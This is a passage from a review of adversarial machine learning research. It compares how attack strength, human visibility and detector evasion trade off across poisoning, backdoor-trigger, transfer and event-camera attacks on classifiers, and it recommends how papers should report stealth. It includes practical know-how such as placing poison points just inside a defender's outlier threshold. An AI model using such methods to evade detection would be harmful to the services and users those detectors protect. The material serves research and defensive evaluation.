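$$\min_\delta\ \text{loss}(x+\delta)+\lambda\, d(x,\,x+\delta)$$

The loss is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and $d$ measures the size or visibility of the change. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $d$ counts relative to the loss. A higher $\lambda$ tends to make the change smaller or less visible, but no value guarantees that the attack succeeds or that the change has a particular size.

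| Control | What the attacker sets | What it guarantees | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Largest change | The change stays within the limit | Success, and visibility within the limit |
| Smallest-change search | The wrong answer | Success on the attacker's own model, if the search finds a solution | Size of the change |
| Penalty | Weight $\lambda$ | Neither success nor size | Both |

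Attackers often combine these controls. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change by solving the penalty version repeatedly with different weights. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) penalise the size of a trigger and adjust the weight to keep success above 99%. They can do this only on substitute models they have trained themselves. Against one ImageNet classifier, their attack succeeded 53.8% of the time when they couldn't inspect the model and 98.6% when they could.

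An attacker can also rewrite a fixed budget as a penalty, as *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does to analyse why attacks carry over from one model to another. In simple problems, every budget has a matching penalty weight, but in problems as irregular as attacks on neural networks, some budgets may have none. Suppose an attacker can choose between doing nothing, a moderate attack with damage 4 and visibility 5, and a strong attack with damage 10 and visibility 10. If the attacker maximises damage minus $\lambda$ times visibility, the scores are 0, $4-5\lambda$ and $10-10\lambda$. The strong attack scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and doing nothing scores highest when it is above 1, so a small change in $\lambda$ can switch the attacker from the strong attack to none. No weight selects the moderate attack, although a visibility limit of 5 does.

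The limit can also apply to the statistical evidence an attack leaves, as with Franzmeyer and colleagues' limit on KL divergence.

### Strong poison stands out

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) gave an early, explicit explanation of why an attacker may do better with a weaker attack. They studied Xiao and colleagues' 2015 poisoning attack, which adds a malicious point to the training data of LASSO, a linear method that selects features by setting many weights to zero. The attacker starts from a random point and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error.

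In this attack, the only limit on how far the point can move is a border that the attacker chooses. When Frederickson and colleagues repeated the original experiment, the point ended up on that border. Pixel values have natural limits, but many other features, such as word counts in an email, do not, so the choice of border is often arbitrary. If the border is tight enough to keep the point among the real data, the point does little damage, but a border wide enough to allow serious damage leaves the point far from the rest of the data.

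The team tested how far the attack points stood out in three datasets of spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. For each dataset, they mixed two attack points with 40 genuine records and scored them all with four standard outlier detectors. Three of the detectors gave the attack points the highest scores on every dataset. A defender who removes the most extreme records would therefore delete the poison before training.

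Frederickson and colleagues' solution was to subtract a weighted outlier penalty from the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{x_c}\ \mathcal W-\phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the attack point, $\mathcal W$ the damage it does, $\Lambda$ a measure of how much it looks like an outlier and $\phi$ the weight. They proposed two versions of $\Lambda$. One is a distance limit:

$$\Lambda(x_c)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } D(x_c,x')>d_{\text{att}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

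$D(x_c,x')$ is the distance from $x_c$ to the nearest real point $x'$, and $d_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's threshold. The penalty works as a fixed budget because it is zero within the threshold and infinite beyond it. $x_c$ can therefore move freely up to the threshold but no further, and changing $\phi$ has no effect. The attacker controls the strength of the attack through $d_{\text{att}}$.

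The other version is graded. It raises the distance to the $k$-th nearest real point, $x_k$, to a chosen power $P$:

$$\Lambda(x_c)=\|x_c-x_k\|_2^P$$

With this penalty, the attack point often got stuck because, as Frederickson and colleagues explain, the $k$-th nearest neighbour changes abruptly as the point moves. Suppose, in one dimension, that there are real points at 0 and 10, the damage equals the attack point's position $x$, and the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance to the nearest real point. Between 0 and 5, the attacker's score (damage minus penalty) is $x-x^2/4$, which peaks at 1 when $x=2$ and falls to −1.25 at $x=5$, where the nearest real point switches from 0 to 10. At $x=10$ the penalty is zero and the score is 10, but an attacker who starts near 0 and takes only small uphill steps stops at $x=2$.

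The team therefore used only the distance limit in its experiments. With $d_{\text{att}}=1$, in nearly all cases the attack points no longer had the highest outlier score, and most scored much lower than before. This held even for detectors that don't use the distance to the nearest point.

### More damage, then none

Frederickson and colleagues measured the damage on artificial data from two overlapping groups. They added one attack point to 50 clean ones, trained the classifier and averaged the results over 50 runs. The defender discarded any point more than a threshold distance $d_{\text{def}}$ from its nearest neighbour.

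| Defence | Accuracy after the attack | Loss from 96.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 8.3 points |
| Removal beyond a distance of 1 | 94.1% | 2.0 points |
| Removal beyond a distance of 3 | 94.2% | 1.9 points |
| Removal beyond a distance of 5 | 93.9% | 2.2 points |

Without a defence, a single training point that made up less than 2% of the data lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Outlier removal prevented about three quarters of that drop.

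While $d_{\text{att}}$ is below $d_{\text{def}}$, the point stays in the training data, and a larger $d_{\text{att}}$ lets the attacker do more damage. Once the point lies beyond $d_{\text{def}}$, the defender deletes it and the damage drops abruptly to zero. An attacker who knows the defender's threshold will therefore place the point just inside it. This adaptive attack is the best the attacker can do against this defence.

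An attacker who has to guess the threshold faces a gamble. Suppose the damage is proportional to $d_{\text{att}}$ and the defender's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5. The point survives with probability $(5-d_{\text{att}})/4$, so the expected damage is

$$\frac{d_{\text{att}}\,(5-d_{\text{att}})}{4}$$

The expected damage is highest at $d_{\text{att}}=2.5$, where it is about 1.56, compared with 1 at the safe threshold of 1. However, the defender catches the attack 37.5% of the time at 2.5. Keeping the defender's threshold secret doesn't stop the attack, but it makes the attacker choose between doing less damage and risking failure.

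A strict threshold can also stop the model from learning from genuine records. If the data drift over time, as when ordinary emails start to mention a new product, new genuine records will lie far from the old ones and the outlier detector will discard them. Frederickson and colleagues point out this drawback but still favour a strict threshold for this example. Their accuracy figures give little support for that choice, because accuracy differs by only 0.2 points between thresholds of 1 and 5. The looser threshold would give nearly the same protection and lose fewer genuine records.

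On the three real datasets, the team varied $d_{\text{att}}$ from 0 to 10, and outlier scores generally rose with it for all four detectors. The team describes this as a trade-off between detectability and strength, but $d_{\text{att}}$ sets how much freedom the attacker has, not how much damage the attack does. The clearest evidence on damage still comes from the team's toy data.

### Are attacks on robust models easier to detect?

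Frederickson and colleagues also claim that a model's robustness affects how easily a defender can detect attacks on it. If two attacks do equal damage, they argue, the one on the more robust model should be easier to detect. This is plausible because a robust model resists small changes, so the attacker has to make larger ones. But they support the claim with a conceptual diagram and a contrast between published attacks, not a measurement. Attacks on a simpler classifier of handwritten digits had produced visibly altered images, while researchers had found attacks on deep networks hard to detect. Those attacks differed in much more than the robustness of the model.

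Later results support the first step of the argument. Ge and colleagues tried their trigger on seven existing classifiers that had been trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. Its success rate ranged from 5.6% to 33.8%, compared with an average of 97.5% on ordinary models for the same 100-class dataset. An attacker who wanted to match the success rate seen on ordinary models would need a stronger trigger, and even that might not work.

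A stronger attack isn't necessarily easier to detect. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector that predicts pixel values and checks for deviations from those predictions. It caught fewer attacks on a model retrained with adversarial examples than on an ordinary one. Early tests suggested that this was because the attacks on the retrained model changed more pixels in a uniform way, which kept the altered pixels closer to the detector's predictions.

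That result doesn't refute the claim, because the comparison used equal budgets and the claim concerns equal damage. The detector also caught more attacks on both models as the budget rose. If an attacker needed a much larger budget to do the same damage to the retrained model, the extra size could outweigh the more favourable form.

*Attack as Defense* (2021) shows that a detector can work well alongside a robust model. The detector missed only three of the paper's sample attacks on a robust classifier of handwritten digits. But these samples don't provide a comparison between robust and ordinary models under attacks that do equal damage, so they can't show that robustness made detection easier.

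A direct test would attack an ordinary and a robust version of the same model, raise each attack's budget until both reached the same success rate, and compare the detector's true positive rates at the same false positive rate. The claim remains a reasonable hypothesis until someone runs this test on several detectors. It is more likely to hold for detectors that respond mainly to the size of a change than for those that respond to its pattern.

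### Turning the dial

A strength sweep repeats an attack at several settings and records both success and visibility. Xu and colleagues did this for UnivIntruder with budgets from 8 to 32 out of 255. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.3% of the time at a budget of 32, 92.9% at 24 and 71.1% at 16. Lowering the budget from 32 to 24 reduced this success rate by only 3.4 points, but lowering it from 24 to 16 reduced it by 21.8. On ImageNet, lowering the budget from 32 to 16 reduced the average success rate from 69.7% to 30.4%.

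Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness judged 100 altered pictures at these strengths. At a budget of 32, they could mostly see the perturbation but called only 32.7% of the pictures abnormal. At 16, nearly all of them rated the pictures as normal, and they saw no perturbation in 64.5%. The other 35.5% is close to the 42% of altered pictures that participants flagged at the same budget in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*.

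The study shows that people noticed less as the budget fell, but not at what point the change becomes invisible. It had only ten volunteers, and if the 100 pictures were spread evenly over four budgets, each budget had only 25. The volunteers also judged only altered pictures, so their false positive rate is unknown.

Ge and colleagues varied the strength of their trigger, CleanSheet, by changing how heavily they blended it into the picture. They call this setting "transparency", although a higher value makes the trigger more opaque. The table shows how often one network, ResNet-44, gave the attacker's chosen label.

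| Trigger strength | 100 classes (probably CIFAR-100) | 10 classes (probably CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.4 | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| 0.6 | 74.4% | 70.4% |
| 0.8 | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The paper labels the two collections the other way round, probably by mistake. A trigger at a tenth of its strength does almost nothing, so the "success rate" should be close to the share of pictures that already belong to the chosen class, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. The 10.2% in the last column therefore does not mean that a very faint trigger fools the classifier one time in ten.

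Success rises slowly at low strengths, steeply between 0.3 and 0.7, and levels off as strength approaches 1. Reducing the strength from 1 to 0.8 lowers success by less than six points, but reducing it from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers success by at least 40 points.

Twenty volunteers judged 50 pictures with strengths from 0.6 to 1, and found them more normal as the trigger became fainter. Even when about 86% of the volunteers noticed the trigger, about 60% still considered the pictures normal, because they took it for a watermark, a reflection or poor image quality. The study did not test visibility in the lower half of the range, where the attack's success falls to almost nothing.

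TRAIL partly covers a picture with random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while steering the result towards a wrong label. The attacker controls the strength by choosing the number of noise steps, $t^*$. With more steps, the model rebuilds more of the picture and so can alter it more. When Xue and colleagues tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps against MobileNet-v2, attack success rose with the number of steps and SSIM fell.

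The main experiments used eight steps, with which the attack fooled MobileNet-v2 99.5% of the time. Two more steps could raise the success rate against that model by at most half a percentage point, while the image would continue to get worse. More steps might still help against other models. SSIM was the only measure of visibility in this sweep, so the results don't show when people would begin to notice the changes.

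Xue and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the picture can drift for a given $t^*$, which holds with a chosen probability. This limit is weaker than a pixel budget because it applies to the diffusion model's compressed version of the picture, it depends on assumptions about the model's errors, and its proof leaves out the steering towards a wrong label. An upper limit also doesn't imply that more steps always cause a larger change.

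### Smooth averages, sudden outcomes

The curves in these sweeps are smooth because they average over many pictures. An attack on a single picture either succeeds or fails, and the strength at which the label flips varies from picture to picture. In the 100-class column above, ResNet-44's success rate rose by 24 points between strengths of 0.4 and 0.5, but by less than one point between 0.9 and 1. Because of this variation, an attacker can predict the success rate over a thousand pictures much better than the result for any one of them.

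Similarly, a single input crosses the detector's threshold suddenly, but the detection rate over many inputs usually rises gradually because their scores differ. The drop in average damage in Frederickson and colleagues' experiment was sudden because the attacker and the defender used the same distance measure and each run had only one attack point. If the defender used a different measure, points with the same $d_{\text{att}}$ would get different outlier scores. The defender would then remove only some of them, and the average damage would fall more gradually as the attacker raised the limit.

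## Do the criteria conflict, and can they be scored together?

Success, invisibility to people and evasion of detectors often conflict, but less strictly than many comparisons suggest. Some attacks do worse than others on all three criteria, and some apparent trade-offs arise because researchers compared attacks at mismatched settings.

### Four attacks, three tests

*How stealthy is stealthy?* scores four attacks on how visible they are to people, how well they evade a detector and how well they survive JPEG compression. Compression matters, though it doesn't detect attacks, because websites routinely compress uploaded pictures, which removes faint detail. Attacks that survive it tend to make coarser changes, which people may see more easily.

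Three of the attacks, SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack, were already well known, and the fourth, ECLIPSE, was the team's own. Each altered pictures of cats until a classifier labelled them "dog". For each attack, the team trained a separate detector, a simple classifier that looked for unusual patterns in a picture's frequencies. For the human test, 127 people rated pictures from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible"). The last column gives the share of ratings that were 0 or 1 ("slightly visible").

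| Attack | Survived compression | Detector's AUC | Caught by detector | Rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 47% | **82.3%** |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 26% | 27.2% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 91% | 8.9% |
| ECLIPSE | **18.7%** | **0.50** | **1%** | 62.6% |

SimBA-DCT's images looked the most convincing to people, but the detector caught nearly half of them. SimBA was harder to detect but plainly visible, and Square Attack was both visible and easy to detect. ECLIPSE did best against compression and the detector, and its images were the second most convincing to people.

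Some of these differences are too small to rely on. ECLIPSE survives compression about three percentage points more often than Square Attack, which could easily be chance with 150 pictures per attack. The AUCs for SimBA and SimBA-DCT each have a margin of error of 0.12, so their order is uncertain too.

The team concludes that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases after compression, but this figure counts pictures for which the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so some of these pictures may no longer have fooled the classifier. The 18.7% in the table counts only pictures for which confidence fell by less than 0.05. The share that still fooled the classifier probably lies between the two figures.

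The clearest sign of conflict comes from ECLIPSE, where a smoothing step helped the attack against compression and the detector but made it easier to see. In a test without smoothing, only 0.7% of the pictures survived compression, and the detector's AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. But when people compared the two versions, more than half found the smoothed one more visible.

The detector and compression tests also used an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the survey used 0.05, so nobody has shown that the same ECLIPSE pictures can pass all three tests. The team was also testing its own attack, with only one type of detector and only cats turned into dogs. Most of the people surveyed were probably under 30.

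### Why an accuracy of 87% meant nothing

The detector trained to find ECLIPSE pictures had an accuracy of 87%, although it caught only 1% of them. This is possible because most of the test pictures were clean. The published rates for all four attacks fit a test set in which about 13% of the pictures were attacked. With 150 attacked and 1,000 clean pictures, a program that calls every picture clean has an accuracy of

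$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}150}\approx 87\%$$

The AUC doesn't depend on this mix, and its value of 0.50 shows that the detector was guessing. Accuracy also understates the differences between attacks. It rises only from 87% for ECLIPSE to 99% for Square Attack, while the share of attacked pictures that the detector catches rises from 1% to 91%.

An AUC can also make a detector look worse than it is. The detector that scored only 0.73 against SimBA-DCT caught 47% of the attacked pictures without flagging any clean ones in the test. Many services would prefer it to a detector with a higher AUC and frequent false alarms.

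### Similar changes, different detection rates

In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli tested whether attacks that change pictures in similar ways are equally successful and equally detectable. If so, researchers could infer success and detectability by measuring the change, and might need fewer attacks to test a defence. Puccetti and colleagues ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 small photographs, using two classifiers. They described each altered picture with four norms and eight measures of image quality, then tried to use these numbers to group the attacks and predict their success and detection.

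This worked for only a few closely related attacks, most consistently for Boundary and HopSkipJump, which both use only the model's final answers. The table gives results for five of the 12 attacks. The two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, each had a false positive rate of about 2%.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Caught by MagNet | Caught by Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 97% | 3% | 4% |
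| Elastic Net | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 23% | 12% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 73% | 78% |
| PGD | 100% | 99% | 100% |

All five attacks nearly always fooled the classifier, but the share the detectors caught ranged from almost none to almost all. Across all 12 attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and MagNet's detection rate was only about 0.3. Detection rates differed even between attacks with similar formulas. MagNet caught Elastic Net far less often than the Carlini–Wagner attack, although Elastic Net is the same attack with an added penalty on the $L_1$ norm.

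However, the attacks differed in strength. The settings for PGD included a limit of 10, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is effectively no limit. Some of the differences in detection therefore come from strength, not method. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that anyone who tests a defence on fewer attacks risks an invalid result. Their data also show that a high success rate can't replace a detection test.

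### Fooling a model the attacker can't access

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds an adversarial example on one model and uses it against another that they can't access. The example can't depend on the quirks of a single model, so it usually needs a larger change. Zhao and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this makes norms less informative. A norm ignores how the changes are arranged, which hardly matters when every change is tiny but can affect whether people notice larger ones.

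Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, extended that comparison of 23 transfer attacks and the PGD baseline. They concluded that stealth "may be at odds with transferability", because the attacks that worked best on unseen models tended to have the worst image scores. The table shows six attacks built on ResNet classifiers and tested on another network, Inception-v3, all with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16 out of 255. A lower LPIPS score means a smaller perceptual change.

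| Attack | Success on the unseen model | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (baseline) | 43.6% | 0.175 |
| DI | 69.8% | 0.176 |
| RFA2 | 89.2% | 0.185 |
| GAPF | 99.2% | 0.250 |
| MI | 55.8% | 0.290 |
| CDA | 97.8% | 0.337 |

Ten graduate students also compared 3,000 pairs of pictures and chose the one with better visual quality in each pair. They rated attacks that use a trained image generator, such as GAPF and CDA, the lowest. These attacks also left the clearest signatures. A network trained to identify which attack produced a picture was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing, and it recognised the generator attacks almost without error. The generator attacks therefore succeeded on unseen models but were less stealthy, both to people and to forensic analysis.

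But a higher success rate doesn't always come with a higher LPIPS. DI succeeded 26 percentage points more often than PGD with practically the same LPIPS, while MI succeeded less often than DI and had a higher LPIPS. The choice of measure matters here too, because by FID, which compares whole collections of pictures, DI's pictures were about twice as far from clean ones as PGD's.

### Pareto frontiers

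One attack *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the attacks that no other attack dominates. In the table above, DI dominates MI, and GAPF dominates CDA. Of all the attacks in the study, PGD, DI, RFA2 and GAPF are on the frontier. An attacker who switches from one of these four to a more successful one must accept a higher LPIPS.

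Which attacks are on the Pareto frontier depends on which criteria are included. ECLIPSE dominates SimBA and Square Attack on compression, detection and visibility. But ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries to the model, more than Square Attack, so it no longer dominates Square Attack if the number of queries also counts.

Comparing attacks at a single budget also measures each one at only one strength, although an attacker can reduce the strength of a strong attack. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* therefore runs each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and compares attacks at equal success rates. At a budget of 16/255, PGD has an average success rate of only 32%. Stronger attacks reach 32% with much smaller budgets, and their images then score better than PGD's on the reported image measures. In another experiment, five attacks compared at a success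 rate of about 63% had LPIPS values from 0.042 to 0.320, and the paper's own versions had the two lowest values.

This is a good argument against ranking attacks at a fixed budget, but the paper goes too far in calling the conflict an artefact. For any one attack, a larger budget still generally raises the success rate and degrades the image. The results refute only the idea that a stronger method must be more visible than a weaker one.

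The evidence is also limited to computed image measures, with no human viewers. The success rates are averages over eight models: seven unseen ones and the one used to build the attack. If PGD always fooled that one, its 32% average would mean a success rate of only about 22% on the unseen models.

### Hidden from one program, visible to another

Even a complete frontier is valid only for the observer used to construct it. The event-camera attack from the first section is a clear example, because its designers know what each program receives.

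Each event in such a recording marks when one pixel got lighter or darker. Many programs count the events in fixed time windows, separately for each pixel and direction of change.

Suppose a window covers eight short time steps and one pixel has events at steps 1, 3 and 6, so its count is 3. If an attacker moves the event from step 3 to step 7, the count is still 3, and a program that receives only the counts gets the same input. But if another program's windows are shifted by four steps, one window ends at step 4 and the next starts at step 5. The move then lowers the first window's count and raises the second's.

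If eight numbers have a fixed total, seven can vary freely, so a program that receives only the totals cannot detect 7/8, or 87.5%, of the possible directions of change. Dipu and colleagues searched these undetectable changes for ones that cause errors in a model that uses the finer timing. The changes they found were physically sizable. In one run on recordings of hand gestures, the attack shifted events by about 180 milliseconds on average without altering any count.

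### Success under a limit and success without an alarm

Dipu and colleagues use two measures of hidden success. To define the first, let $A(X)$ be the list of counts that observer $A$ receives from a recording $X$, and let $X'$ be the altered recording. The visible change is the total change in the counts divided by the total count:

$$D_A=\frac{\|A(X')-A(X)\|_1}{\|A(X)\|_1}$$

The *stealth-constrained attack success rate* is the share of recordings on which the attack succeeds and this change stays within a tolerance $\tau$. The second measure is the undetected attack success rate (UASR) from the first section:

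$$\text{SC-ASR}_A(\tau)=\Pr[\text{success and }D_A\le\tau],\qquad \text{UASR}=\Pr[\text{success and no alarm}]$$

Both leave out recordings that the model got wrong before the attack.

The table compares five attacks on the same model. Null, the team's own attack, never moves an event out of its window, while Free can move events anywhere in time. Yu, SDA and Yao are published attacks. With $\tau=0$, only attacks that leave every count unchanged qualify.

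| Attack | Attack success rate | Success with counts unchanged | Undetected success | Average $D_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | 100% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.198 |
| Free | 94.6% | 0% | 92.1% | 0.194 |
| Null | 74.9% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 0 |
| Yao | 64.0% | 0% | 35.6% | 0.523 |
| SDA | 40.6% | 0% | 40.6% | 0.010 |

Yu has the most undetected successes, but all of them change the counts. Only Null can guarantee concealment from the counting program, but it ranks third in undetected successes. Yao succeeds more often than SDA but has fewer undetected successes.

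The rankings differ because an attack can change an observer's input in ways that a given detector doesn't use. This detector was trained only on clean recordings and did no better than guessing on every attack except Yao. The high undetected rates for Yu and Free therefore reflect a weak detector as much as stealthy attacks. The team set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean recordings, but it flagged only about 2.5% of those in the test, which makes all the attacks look somewhat better hidden.

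One weakness of requiring unchanged counts is that it does not distinguish small changes from large ones. SDA changed the counts by 1% on average and Yao by 52%, yet both score zero.

### What happens when more observers are added

Dipu and colleagues next required the attack to leave the counts unchanged for several programs at once, each with its windows shifted by a different amount. They reran the search for each combination. The last two columns show the attack's success against two models.

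| Observers to satisfy | Directions hidden from all of them | Success against ConvSNN | Success against SEW-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.5% | 74.9% | 38.0% |
| Two | 75.0% | 61.9% | 29.5% |
| Three | 62.5% | 37.2% | 20.7% |

Adding an observer can never enlarge the space in which an attack stays hidden. Here, adding two cut the success rate by about half. This isn't a general defence, because the attack still succeeded almost every time against a third model, a GRU network. These results also come from only one search method. In a related test, another method found successful attacks in the same blind space about three percentage points more often, so a better search might raise these success rates too.

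The team also kept the original attacks and varied the observer's windows at random. About 97.5% of the random schedules changed the counts. Those counts therefore contained evidence of the attack, though a detector would not necessarily have found it.

### Why a threshold applied afterwards does not trace a frontier

Researchers can take a finished set of attacked recordings, lower the tolerance $\tau$ and count the successes that remain. For Free, averaged over three training runs, 95% remain at $\tau = 0.20$, 60% at 0.195, 1% at 0.19 and none at 0.18. This seems to show that Free can't succeed with a smaller change.

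But Free had no penalty for larger changes, so it moved nearly all the events it could into other windows. It could move 10% of the events, and each event that leaves its window alters two counts, so its largest possible $D_A$ is about 0.20. When Dipu and colleagues reran it with a limit on how far each event could move, it still succeeded 37.7% of the time, with an average $D_A$ of only 0.04.

Filtering finished attacks discards those that exceed the limit but does not replace them with attacks designed to stay within it. The resulting curve is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve at each tolerance, and the true frontier may lie well above it. As Dipu and colleagues note, researchers have to optimise the attack again at every value of $\tau$ to trace the frontier. Even then, they find it only if each search finds the best attack.

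The same applies to a detector's threshold. An ROC curve is based on a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could do by designing a new attack for each threshold.

### One score or several?

Suppose attack A fools a model on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and a detector catches 800 of those successes. Attack B fools the model on 500 inputs, and the same detector, at the same false positive rate, catches 100 of those successes.

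| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Successes caught | 800 | 100 |
| Undetected attack success rate | 10% | 40% |

A succeeds more often, but B has four times as many undetected successes. Which attack is more dangerous depends on how the detector is used. If it checks only a randomly chosen share $c$ of the inputs, A has $900-800c$ undetected successes on average and B has $500-100c$. A has more whenever $c$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%.

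Undetected success is a good single score when an alarm reliably stops the harm, an assumption behind Franzmeyer and colleagues' adjusted damage scores as well. The separate success and detection rates only set limits on it. If a share $a$ of attacks succeed and a share $m$ go unflagged, then

$$\max(0,\ a+m-1)\ \le\ \text{UASR}\ \le\ \min(a,\ m)$$

With $a=m=50\%$, the undetected attack success rate could be anything from 0 to 50%. It is zero if the detector catches exactly the attacks that work, and 50% if it catches exactly those that fail.

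Even so, the score doesn't show how often an attack triggers an alarm. An undetected attack success rate of 40% could describe an attack that always works but triggers an alarm 60% of the time, or one that works 40% of the time and never triggers an alarm. In the first case, the service can investigate the alarms and block the attacker, but in the second it may not know it is being attacked.

Averages of unlike criteria are harder to justify, because the result depends on the weights. If a score averages the share of pictures that survived compression with the share of ratings that were 0 or 1, SimBA-DCT beats ECLIPSE only when the ratings carry more than about 47% of the weight. The data provide no basis for choosing one weight over another. A harmonic mean avoids explicit weights but, as the tabular benchmark showed, can let one very good value hide several bad ones.

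Reporting each criterion separately avoids these problems, provided that all the measurements come from the same attacked inputs. A paper can then add a combined score for a specific use, with its weights stated. This score can't replace the separate results, because readers with other priorities couldn't recover them from it.

### What a paper should state

The event-camera results show that a paper claiming stealth has to name the observer and describe what that observer receives. It also has to specify the reference used for comparison. For human observers, it must say whether they could see the original, some clean samples or no reference, which made a large difference in *Hide and Seek*. For a detector, it must describe the clean data used to build the detector and set its threshold. A claim that people can't tell attacked inputs from clean ones needs an equivalence test with a stated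 tolerance, as in *SCOOTER*.

Researchers should report detection rates with the false alarm rate measured on clean test inputs, since it may differ from the rate they aimed for. Accuracy isn't a substitute for these two rates, especially when the test contains far more clean inputs than attacked ones.

The strength of the attack should be the same in every test. When strengths differ, as in the tests of ECLIPSE, good results for visibility and detection may come from different images. Reporting results at several strengths is better still, because readers can then compare attacks at equal success and see whether a weaker setting would have been enough.

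Finally, the paper should state what the attacker knew about the detector and whether the researchers optimised the attack against it, because many detectors stop only attackers who don't know about them.

An invented example that meets these requirements is: "The attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 out of 255 and full knowledge of the detector. Of the images the classifier had labelled correctly, the attack fooled it on 62%, and both fooled it and evaded the detector on 35%. The detector's measured false positive rate was 1%. People who had seen clean samples, but not the originals, flagged 30% of the same attacked images and 12% of clean ones." This is longer than calling the attack "imperceptible and undetectable", but it lets another team repeat the test.
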